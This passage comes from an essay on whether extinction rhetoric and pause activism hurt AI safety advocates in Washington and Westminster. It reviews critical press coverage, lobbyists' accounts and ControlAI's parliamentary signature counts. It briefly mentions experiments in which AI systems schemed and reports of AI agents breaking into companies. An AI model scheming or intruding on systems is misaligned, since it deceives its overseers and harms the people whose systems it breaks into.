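Critics with opposing politics repeated the same story. The AI Now Institute, which wants tougher rules for technology companies, cites Clarke's article in a passage of *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* arguing that extinction worries often eclipsed the material harms of corporate control over AI. The British online magazine spiked declared in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) that "weirdos have captured Westminster". It argued that this happened because billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, had bought respectability for fringe beliefs.

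### The Horizon fellows

A month after Clarke's article, on 13 October, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen of the Horizon Institute's AI fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

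Much of the criticism concerned conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought sending the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide its source. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that was only nominally independent.

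Other critics were more concerned with what the fellows' backers wanted Congress to discuss. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering. He also thought Congress might give AI only one burst of attention, and that time spent on extinction would then be taken from other issues.

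Bordelon does not mention protests or a pause. He presents the extinction statement as another funding link, because the Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The most far-reaching policy in the article is licensing, which Altman himself had urged Congress to adopt.

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, emailed several people a licensing proposal that he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it and his name "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said this was because the proposal was not yet final, which may well be true. But a group that works privately can always be accused of secrecy, unlike activists who print their demand on a placard. This puts the group's credibility at risk even if no activist has ever said anything foolish.

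Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and he called the idea that money motivated its donors or grantees "misguided". He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller rivals. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Bordelon had found a document from August 2022 that partly contradicts this by offering places to people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both large recipients of the money, said donors did not influence their conclusions.

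Levine and Zwetsloot also pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress, pay for congressional fellows. Horizon was more newsworthy because its main funder had ties to AI companies and worried about the end of the world. Extinction rhetoric therefore helped make the governance groups a target, but their own donors and researchers had worried about extinction for years.

The congressional offices' replies to Bordelon are better evidence about credibility than the criticism is. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson played down his fellow's part in AI policy, possibly to create some distance. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his office benefited from fellows' expertise, and the Senate Commerce Committee had since hired its fellow full-time. None of the offices that replied said it regretted the arrangement, though an office would be unlikely to admit that to a reporter.

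Other journalists repeated the accusation. Four days later Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described the fellowships as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials from the inside. She mentioned them alongside the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies had spent on lobbying in 2022. She clearly used guilt by association, but the association was with the AI industry, and she barely mentioned catastrophe. She also left out the replies from Horizon and Open Philanthropy.

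The coverage was not all hostile. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that several well-funded groups had opened in recent months, most with EA links and some in favour of limits on advanced models. In November, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) introduced an interview with Zwetsloot by describing Horizon as a supplier of public servants who understand technology.

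### Nuclear war and a "tainted word"

Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (Politico, December 2023) gives the credibility charge much more support. Its main subject is still EA money and staff in Washington, but a few paragraphs in, it turns to Yudkowsky's view that stopping a dangerous AI would be worth a nuclear war. Zach Graves, who ran the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the idea ridiculous. Bordelon concedes that most EAs "aren't quite so militant", but only after introducing readers to the movement through its most alarming position.

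Leicht and Levin expect the damage to happen this way, with a radical's real statement colouring a long article about people who mostly want something milder. The pause also appears at the end of a list of what EAs and their allies were seeking: reporting rules for advanced models, licences, restrictions on open-source models, controls on combining AI with biotechnology, and even a complete pause on giant AI experiments. A hurried reader could easily take these five proposals for a single programme.

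Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology no longer wanted to describe his field as AI safety because "it's a tainted word now", and preferred "systems safety". Bordelon attributes this change to EA's takeover of the AI safety discussion. Dobbe had first met EAs at Berkeley about ten years earlier. He thought billionaires' money had sped up the spread of EA ideas there, and singled out Open Philanthropy's early grants to a Berkeley research centre. He doesn't mention the pause letter, PauseAI or Yudkowsky. His remark is good evidence that one academic found the name embarrassing by 2023, but he held the funders and researchers responsible.

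Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former EA, came closest to Levin's argument. He repeated what he called a rumour that EAs in Washington were having trouble getting officials to listen because they didn't request modest, concrete things. "They were asking for huge things," he said. But the people he described were meeting officials, which makes them closer to the governance groups than to street activists.

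An anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington said that frightening hyperbole can impress a policymaker in the first two meetings, but that the subject fades if nobody brings something for the policymaker to do. If that is right, extinction rhetoric gets policymakers' attention at first, and the harm comes from having no workable proposal to follow it. A good bill would fix this, and the governance groups say they provide that.

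Much of the remaining criticism is about EA's culture rather than policy. People told Bordelon about group houses, polyamory, and a habit of going by three initials, as Bankman-Fried did. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, called EA a cult. Those details might put off an aide more than any policy proposal, and banning street protest would not have removed them.

Three lawmakers in the article objected to the field's priorities, and none of them mentioned a pause or a protest. Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about existential risk, but that AI was already affecting who gets a job. Representative Valerie Foushee thought dramatic risks distracted Congress from bias and disinformation. Representative Ted Lieu wondered why the groups that lobbied him rarely asked for rules on facial recognition, though he thought most of the people who talked about existential threats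 were sincere.

The article also describes a movement that was doing well. Graves called its work in Washington "not a bad early effort", and Senator Mitt Romney said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that a wide range of experts now recognised the risks and that people had called his group's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. Samuel Hammond, an economist at Graves's think tank and an ally of EA, said people could work on present and future harms together. He also accused the other side of astroturfing, so both sides were already making that charge.

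### Doomers in the agencies

By March 2024 the American news site The Daily Beast had used the label in a headline, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. The article describes the doomers as "new age ideologues" who think AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity. That misstates the usual argument, which is about what a very capable system would do, whether or not it is conscious.

The article's main targets are people with official or semi-official roles. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training chatbots, was in line for a post at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Jason Matheny ran RAND, which had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Edouard Harris had co-written a State Department-funded report that recommended possible jail time for unauthorised AI development. Harris insisted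 he was not an effective altruist, but didn't respond to a request for comment. Yudkowsky appears further down, with the disputed claim that his TIME essay proposed nuclear strikes and a note that he denied it.

The Daily Beast cites extinction rhetoric but no protest or demand for a pause. It says that Christiano's estimate of about a 50% chance of catastrophe once AI systems reach human-level intelligence contributed to the controversy over his appointment. It also relays a report by the technology site VentureBeat that a mutiny was brewing among the institute's staff. The report is second-hand, but if the credibility charge is right, we would expect officials to turn against a colleague in this way because he talked about doom. They were upset by Christiano's own estimate, so quieter activists would not have protected him.

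Other officials in the article seem comfortable with such talk. Schumer asked people at a Senate forum for their "P(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission, gave hers as 15%. The Daily Beast presents this as proof of infiltration. Schumer probably doesn't find the movement's jargon off-putting, since he used it with invited guests.

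### Did the label move towards activists?

In 2023, there were too few pause activists to be an obvious target for critics. If their activism damages the credibility of AI safety policy, we would expect critics to have named them more often as they became better known.

The first clear case is an essay in the American political magazine Palladium, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025). Landau-Taylor lists PauseAI among "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists", alongside governance organisations such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety. He says that opponents coined the label and that many of the people it describes find it somewhat offensive. He apologises for using it, explaining that the coalition has no agreed name of its own.

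Landau-Taylor argues that the whole coalition defeats itself; he doesn't say that PauseAI embarrasses the other organisations on the list. He argues that the coalition inspired rich technologists to found the companies it now fears by telling them that AI would be immensely powerful. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the field, was an early investor in DeepMind, and Yudkowsky's arguments inspired the founders of OpenAI. If the coalition now tells the American government the same thing, he expects the government to fund military AI, as it has funded military uses of other powerful technologies. He considers "pause" a euphemism for halting research, and adds that most of the coalition thinks a pause desirable but impractical.

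This prediction assumes that the government will believe the coalition. Landau-Taylor says its members have been very good at gaining power and have far more intellectual authority than AI's other critics. He also knew the people involved, and in 2013 he argued with leaders of the movement about whether their campaign would speed up AI. Guilt by association is supposed to work on officials who can't tell the groups apart, but Landau-Taylor could tell them apart and grouped them together because he thought they shared a mistake.

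Dobbe, who had given up the name "AI safety", thought EAs had spoiled it for engineers. Landau-Taylor blames outsiders instead. He says people who feared extinction used the name for their work until others with smaller concerns took it over, so they moved to "AI alignment" and then lost that too. Dobbe and Landau-Taylor may both be right about their own circles, but we can't tell who damaged the name just because people stopped using it.

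David Sacks's accusation of November 2025 deserves more weight because he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he claimed Americans distrust AI because of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a few donors. She identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

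Weiss-Blatt's map includes groups that want a moratorium, but Sacks blames the funder. The $1 billion is her estimate of everything those donors have spent on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, not just on publicity. Open Philanthropy, for example, has paid for technical research. PauseAI's total spending of under $600,000 would be less than 0.06% of that sum. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the gap isn't evidence of the donors' influence unless it widened as they spent more.

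Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and poses unprecedented risks, and said that leaders of both parties shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the network was more fragmented and less sinister than Sacks suggested. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction. If he is right, donors who stress extinction can't have created most of the distrust.

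Sacks's charge is close to what Leicht feared, that real support would look bought. It shows that a senior official with influence over policy was willing to dismiss public concern in this way. But Sacks had close ties to venture capital and had long favoured light regulation, so he may have found a convenient reason for a view he already held.

Horizon was also still being criticized in the second half of 2025, when the Washington Examiner complained in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows had worked on controls on chip exports to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill giving American customers priority for the best chips. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what each fellow works on. By then, it had placed nine fellows with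 Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some of those placements may date from before Politico's report, but the criticism clearly hadn't shut Horizon out of Congress.

| Text | Whom it names | Main complaint | Protest cited? | Pause demand cited? | Extinction rhetoric cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Politico Europe, September 2023 | Sunak's advisers, British institutes, EA donors | Industry influence, neglect of present harms | No | Yes, as a source of the field's influence | Yes, as a source of influence |
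| Bordelon, Politico, October 2023 | Open Philanthropy, Horizon, RAND | Conflicts of interest, neglect of present harms | No | No | Yes, as the funder's agenda |
| Bordelon, Politico, December 2023 | EAs in Washington, Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky | Money, zeal, strange culture | No | Yes, last of five demands | Yes, including nuclear war |
| The Daily Beast, March 2024 | Christiano, Matheny, Harris, Yudkowsky | Infiltration of government | No | No | Yes, as a cause of controversy |
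| Landau-Taylor, January 2025 | PauseAI and several governance groups | A strategy that speeds AI up | No | Yes, as a confused plan | Yes, as an inspiration to AI companies |
| Washington Examiner, 2025 | Horizon, Open Philanthropy, RAND | Influence on export controls | No | No | Yes, as background |
| Sacks, in Roytburg, November 2025 | Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried | Donors manufactured distrust of AI | No | Only through Weiss-Blatt's map | Yes, as propaganda |

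None of the seven articles blames a protest. This means little for those from 2023 and 2024, because almost nobody attended the marches then. The most common complaint is about money. Extinction rhetoric appears in all seven, but much of it came from the funders, researchers and company heads whom the critics were attacking anyway. The best support for the case against radicals is that two of the articles use Yudkowsky's position on nuclear war to characterise a much wider group.

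The seven articles also share sources, so they are less independent than they look. Raji appears in both of Politico's Washington articles, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former EA, is a source for Politico in both the US and Europe. The Washington Examiner repeats Stretton's remark from Politico's Horizon report word for word. A staffer who read all seven might think that all of Washington distrusted EA, when a few critics supplied much of the material.

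A writer's choice of target can also make activism seem less or more damaging than it is. Opponents may attack a bill's donors because secret money makes a better story, even if officials dislike the bill because it reminds them of a hunger strike. Or opponents may quote Yudkowsky because he interests readers more than a cost estimate would, even if officials object to the bill because of its cost.

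### The autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon gave his warning in September 2026 as he resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei then called for the industry to slow down. Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Trump largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. Sacks, who had blamed donors ten months earlier, now blamed AI companies. He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation and described the panic as a ploy by major players, as Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

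dossier.today's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* applies the label to Amodei, Altman and Coxon. The essay accuses them of wanting a cartel, because small competitors could not afford to comply with the rules that Amodei proposed, and of wanting a "U.N. for AI" that would have to include China. It mentions activists only as part of a wider network. Its main objection is close to what Raji had said about licensing in 2023, though Raji wanted Congress to protect people from bias and the essay wants American companies to move faster. By this point "doomer" could mean the head of a company that was building the most powerful AI systems in the world. Critics had broadened the label, but mostly towards people with more power than the activists.

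Street protesters eventually became a target in their own right. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Welborn (2026) mocked a small demonstration. Welborn held the custom T-shirts and robots against the protesters because they made the event look staged. This repeats the astroturfing charge, which critics can easily make against any group that prints matching shirts.

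A week later Crozier (2026), in *Activist network wants you scared of AI*, criticized a network of anti-capitalist groups that had added AI to their older complaints about the American economy and military. According to the headline, they object to AI unless China is using it. Leicht feared that a broad movement would attract allies like these. But this suspicion would hurt the governance groups only if it spread from anti-capitalists to think tanks, some of which back export controls against China. Opponents would find it harder to connect those think tanks to the anti-capitalists than to Open Philanthropy.

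Lawmakers were meanwhile seeking out Nate Soares, one of the most radical people in the field. Soares is MIRI's president and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a magazine report that Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington that September, and about six came, asking how much time was left and what they should do. The account is Soares's own, and Mowshowitz shares his worries. But the visits took place while the U.S. president was calling such worries fearmongering, and opponents' writings would not have led anyone to expect them.

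## What people who meet lawmakers report

People who talk to lawmakers for a living can report what aides say when a visitor brings up extinction. But nearly all of them are advocates or funders, and many are describing how well their own method works.

### Levin and Wasil in Washington

Levin's main evidence that radicals had hurt the field was the phrase "bombing datacenters", which he regularly heard in conversation. Some speakers concluded that doomers want crazy things and should be ignored. Speakers often used the phrase to argue that people in AI safety are socially clumsy and don't understand politics. Levin admitted that it sometimes seemed to make a less radical idea sound more reasonable, which would be a positive radical flank effect. He didn't say whether the speakers were officials or how often he heard each use, so his report can't show whether Yudkowsky's essay did more harm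 than good. But it does trace a bad impression to one radical's words, unlike a general complaint about doomers.

Akash Wasil, the critic who told Levin that officials mind ignorance more than radicalism, based that view on his own meetings. He had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers from outside the AI safety world what annoyed them about meetings or wasted their time. None complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that don't understand why something can't happen. For example, a visitor might be upset that a plan isn't progressing without realising that it needs one committee's approval and funding from another. Wasil also found that many staffers were curious about ideas that AI safety people had been nervous about raising, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

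Wasil asked open questions, so he didn't suggest answers. But people asked about annoying meetings will name whatever annoys them most often, and aides see many more unprepared lobbyists than doomers. An aide who had refused to meet "the bombing people" would have no meeting with them to report. Few people would tell a visitor from AI safety that his colleagues sound mad. The wide range Wasil gives, 20 to 40, also suggests that he was working from memory.

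The two accounts can be reconciled. Levin often heard people cite the airstrike line as a sign of political ignorance, which is also what Wasil's policymakers complained about. Perhaps a radical demand is most damaging when it suggests that the person making it doesn't know how government works. If so, a treaty text that answers an aide's practical questions should damage the field's credibility much less than a slogan about airstrikes.

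The commenter who denied that Congress rewards small requests also doubted that policymakers care much about credibility and consensus, except perhaps in the executive branch, where officials want to be seen as faithfully carrying out the law. If that's right, a doomer image would do more damage in an agency than in a senator's office. Leicht reports that senior executive branch officials dismiss advice they can link to safety funders, but they do so because of the funding, and would do so even if nobody had protested for a pause.

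Commentators reason the same way. In *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), the conservative opinion site RedState attacked Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), partly because Jaan Tallinn supports one of the groups consulted on it. The article shows that the argument is circulating, but not that any official has acted on it.

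### Blunt talk with American officials

Nate Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that caution causes the problem it is meant to avoid. He thinks listeners pick up on embarrassment, so an advocate who treats the fear of extinction as shameful teaches officials to do the same. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that a superintelligence would wipe everyone out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

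Soares says he isn't free to share the details of such dinners. Sceptics have told him the officials were probably just saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear. A politician at dinner with several people from AI safety has a reason to sound worried about AI.

Soares thinks he and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals for advance praise of their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but when Soares wrote, none of them would endorse it publicly.

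That silence is some of the best evidence for the credibility charge. These members had apparently read a very blunt argument and liked it, but still didn't want their names on it. They may have feared looking like doomers. They may also have had ordinary reasons, since a politician who endorses a book can be asked to defend anything in it. Either way, private meetings can go well while the subject remains risky in public, so an advocate who judges only by the meetings will be too optimistic.

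Soares also describes a disagreement with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. After the governor vetoed it, the friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed to communicate the danger. In his view, politicians saw it as an attempt by big companies to control a normal young industry, and because it mostly required annual reports, they had no reason to think anyone feared extinction. He concedes that both of them took the events as support for what they already believed. The friend later said that the book's endorsements didn't quite fit their model of what Washington would accept, but that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

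Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger plainly, and he accepts that arrogance can put people off. One commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener may then feel unable to object. The commenter had drawn criticism for doing this in a talk.

Pause activists have also met congressional staff. *PauseCon*, a PauseAI gathering, combined lobbying training and meetings with sign-making and a protest. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes the meetings as hard to evaluate but broadly positive, with useful questions from staff. The volunteers asked for a treaty between the United States and China to halt the most advanced AI, and also for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill. So people who protest can get into congressional offices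 and make a modest request. But congressional staff routinely meet constituents and are polite to them, so these meetings may reveal little about what staff later say to think tanks, which is what matters for the governance groups.

### ControlAI's briefings

The most testimony comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti. It came out of the same group of people as Leahy and Alfour's 2023 post. Alfour devised its plan for approaching democratic institutions, and Leahy runs its American work. Its staff visit lawmakers and tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their results are evidence of how lawmakers respond to extinction rhetoric and, more recently, to maximal demands, but not to protest, since the staff don't march.

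The British campaign began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) says it started with cold outreach to all British lawmakers, but does not say how many people received an email. Leticia García Martínez, who led most of the meetings, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually because they had tried a chatbot for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

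García Martínez starts by showing the lawmaker the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and explaining who signed it. If she claimed on her own authority that AI could kill everyone, the lawmaker would ask why anyone should believe her. The lawmaker reads the names of Nobel laureates and company heads, and sometimes remarks on finding Bill Gates there. She then explains that developers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line, and describes experiments in which AI systems schemed. If the lawmaker suspects company heads of hyping their products, she points to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who were willing to give up shares worth millions.

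This method relies on the quick signs that Levin thinks busy officials use and on a statement he had praised. ControlAI's results are therefore compatible with his warning about maximal demands, but they are hard to reconcile with the stronger view that mentioning "extinction" ends a conversation.

García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to a number of staffers and MPs, they all told her that nobody would sign anything containing that word. By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed it. This is the clearest result in any of the testimony, because people who knew Parliament well made a specific prediction about their colleagues and were wrong. Other reports of what lawmakers won't tolerate hearing may rest on similar guesses.

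The statement that the lawmakers signed does not call for a pause or a ban, however. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, which a signer can accept without sharing that view. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It then calls on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". García Martínez says that ControlAI moved on to the case for prohibiting superintelligence as parliamentarians came to understand the subject.

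The signatories listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include mainstream figures such as Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Sir John Whittingdale, a senior Conservative MP. Not all of the campaign's supporters want less AI. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, leads the parliamentary campaign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her warning of an existential risk. Asked what success would look like, she mentions guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI.

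*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an EA Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest count. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft.

| Date | British briefings or meetings | British lawmakers who signed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians briefed | About 1 in 3 of those briefed | García Martínez |
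| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only | More than 100 | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | Not given | More than 125 | Ahmed |

In February 2026, 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Of the 125 signatories in May, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

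lgonza estimates that about 48.5% of the lawmakers who were briefed signed afterward, leaving out those who signed without a meeting. Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings would overstate that rate, because it would count people who signed without a meeting. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different lawmaker who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% rate would yield about 78 signatures. Nearly 50 people would then have signed some other way, perhaps by email or after talking to a colleague. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails.

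The share of briefed lawmakers who signed rose from a third in May 2025 to about half overall, so well over half of those briefed later must have signed. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself as supporters introduced colleagues. She also credits sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt existing law, and the visible speed of AI progress. Support would have been less likely to spread from colleague to colleague if the subject carried a serious stigma in Parliament, though someone who signs because a trusted colleague has signed may have thought very little about extinction.

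ControlAI has less to report from the United States, where Levin and Leicht make their claims. Miotti says that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. According to lgonza, only 18 of its American contacts were members of Congress, and the rest were staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings followed, and Miotti, Leahy and the head of MIRI were among those who testified. The UK Parliament could easily be more receptive to ControlAI's message than the US Congress, since industry money and rivalry with China influence the American debate more.

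### Were the experts wrong?

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, published on 21 February, Alfour (2026) says that before ControlAI's campaign began, many policy experts warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some recommended that ControlAI focus on current issues. "They were wrong," he writes, citing more than 150 briefings and 112 signatures. He thinks persuading lawmakers is the easy part, and the real obstacles are getting their attention, informing them, and finding something useful for each of them to do.

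Alfour doesn't name the experts or quote their advice, so readers can't check how confident they were. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* offers some second-hand support for his account. It reports an interview in which he said that an early result, 20 signatures from 60 meetings, had greatly surprised the AI safety people he told.

A critic replied beneath the post that only 35 of the 112 signatories were MPs, out of 650 in total. The critic searched for what five of those 35, chosen at random, had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence, but for the other four the critic found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres. The critic also found that 33 MPs had signed a motion on the dangers of chatbots the same month, and concluded that plenty of MPs dislike AI in general and will sign things that say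 so.

Alfour answered that he was only rebutting the claim that these subjects lay outside the Overton window. He seems to be right that they were inside it, at least in Britain. The critic replied that the post also treated people at testing organisations and more cautious think tanks as misguided or worse. If the experts had advised ControlAI to seek more money for the government's AI Security Institute, for example, a list of signatures wouldn't show that their advice was bad.

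ControlAI's list of its supporters also doesn't measure harm to moderates, since a radical group can succeed while making their work harder. Measuring that harm would require asking the lawmakers ControlAI briefed, especially those who declined to sign, whether they became less willing to meet a governance group afterward.

### The lawmakers who never replied

ControlAI's figures cover only people who agreed to a meeting or signed without one. About 59 of the 140 first briefings were with MPs or their offices. The outreach had gone to every MP, so these briefings reached fewer than one in ten of them. García Martínez attributes the silence mainly to overflowing inboxes, and says nobody was ever angry with her even though she followed up relentlessly. But a lawmaker who thought the subject ridiculous could have deleted the email without replying.

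The share of lawmakers who sign after a meeting can stay the same even if activists damage the reputation of AI safety. Suppose a group writes to 1,000 lawmakers. If AI safety has a good reputation, 300 agree to meet and half of them sign, which makes 150 signatures. If activists have damaged that reputation, only 150 agree to meet and half of them sign, which makes 75. The group has lost half its support, but it reports a 50% success rate in both cases. To detect the damage, it would need to publish how many lawmakers it approached and how many refused, and compare those figures with a similar period without the activists.

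García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that an idea is stupid or that a meeting has wasted their time. She therefore ignores compliments and looks for signatures, introductions to colleagues and offers to sponsor events, which makes her evidence better than an anecdote about a friendly dinner. Her list of common obstacles includes unimpressive experiences with chatbots, defeatism, and trust that company boards will stop anything dangerous, but not the behaviour of activists. Since so few of these lawmakers knew much about AI, many may never have heard of PauseAI, in which case it could have done little damage to their view of AI safety policy. Or they may have been too tactful to mention it to another group that talks about extinction.

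ControlAI also has a reason to remember what went well. Miotti's impact report ends by inviting donors to get in touch, and lgonza concludes that more funding for ControlAI would be among the best ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Levin's and Leicht's accounts call for the same caution, because Levin funds governance groups and Leicht openly opposes movement-building.

Former Senate staff such as Wagstaff and Booth have less at stake than advocates and no longer need to be polite to lobbyists. If asked in confidence which groups they avoided and why, they could provide a better test of whether pause activism damages credibility than another advocate's tally. Wagstaff, who gave the talk *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, when the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay were still recent. Booth's *AI Governance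 and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* also draws on work in the Senate, and concentrates on federal agencies, gaps in oversight and the consumer laws that already cover AI in finance.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that April at which House subcommittee members from both parties talked among themselves about AI. They discussed existential fears as well as narrower worries, such as federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. They evidently didn't regard frightening talk about AI as something only cranks do, though that doesn't tell us what they think of people who demand a halt.

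### What a signature is worth

A signature shows that a lawmaker heard or read the request and was willing to agree publicly. That is some evidence against the charge that activism damages credibility, since the charge predicts that lawmakers would refuse to engage. However, a signature is easy to give and doesn't commit anyone to a vote. Another of Alfour's commenters said that people may sign vague statements once they are paying attention, but that lawmakers will pass laws that stop companies making a great deal of money only if they are truly convinced. Alfour didn't dispute that such laws had yet to pass. He wants to lead lawmakers through a series of public actions, each harder than the one before.

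lgonza's comparison with other British campaigns gives a sense of scale. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005 and preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008, won the signatures of 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons. It had around 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations behind it. ControlAI had about 46 MPs in May 2026, or 7%. It had worked for much less time on a much less familiar subject, and lgonza ranks it at or near the top of the group for speed. Recruiting backbenchers quickly is still a long way from having a majority.

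The British government controls most of what Parliament passes, and ControlAI, which concentrated on backbenchers, had hardly any access to the government. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. No minister at the department responsible for AI met ControlAI in that time. ControlAI did brief the Prime Minister's office.

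The campaign has since made a much larger demand. ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government said that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. In May, 93 members of the two houses had signed the milder statement. If most of the 70 came from that group, the demand for a ban had put off surprisingly few of the 93, although by September they had also read about AI agents breaking into companies.

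## Experiments and surveys on radical and moderate wings of other movements

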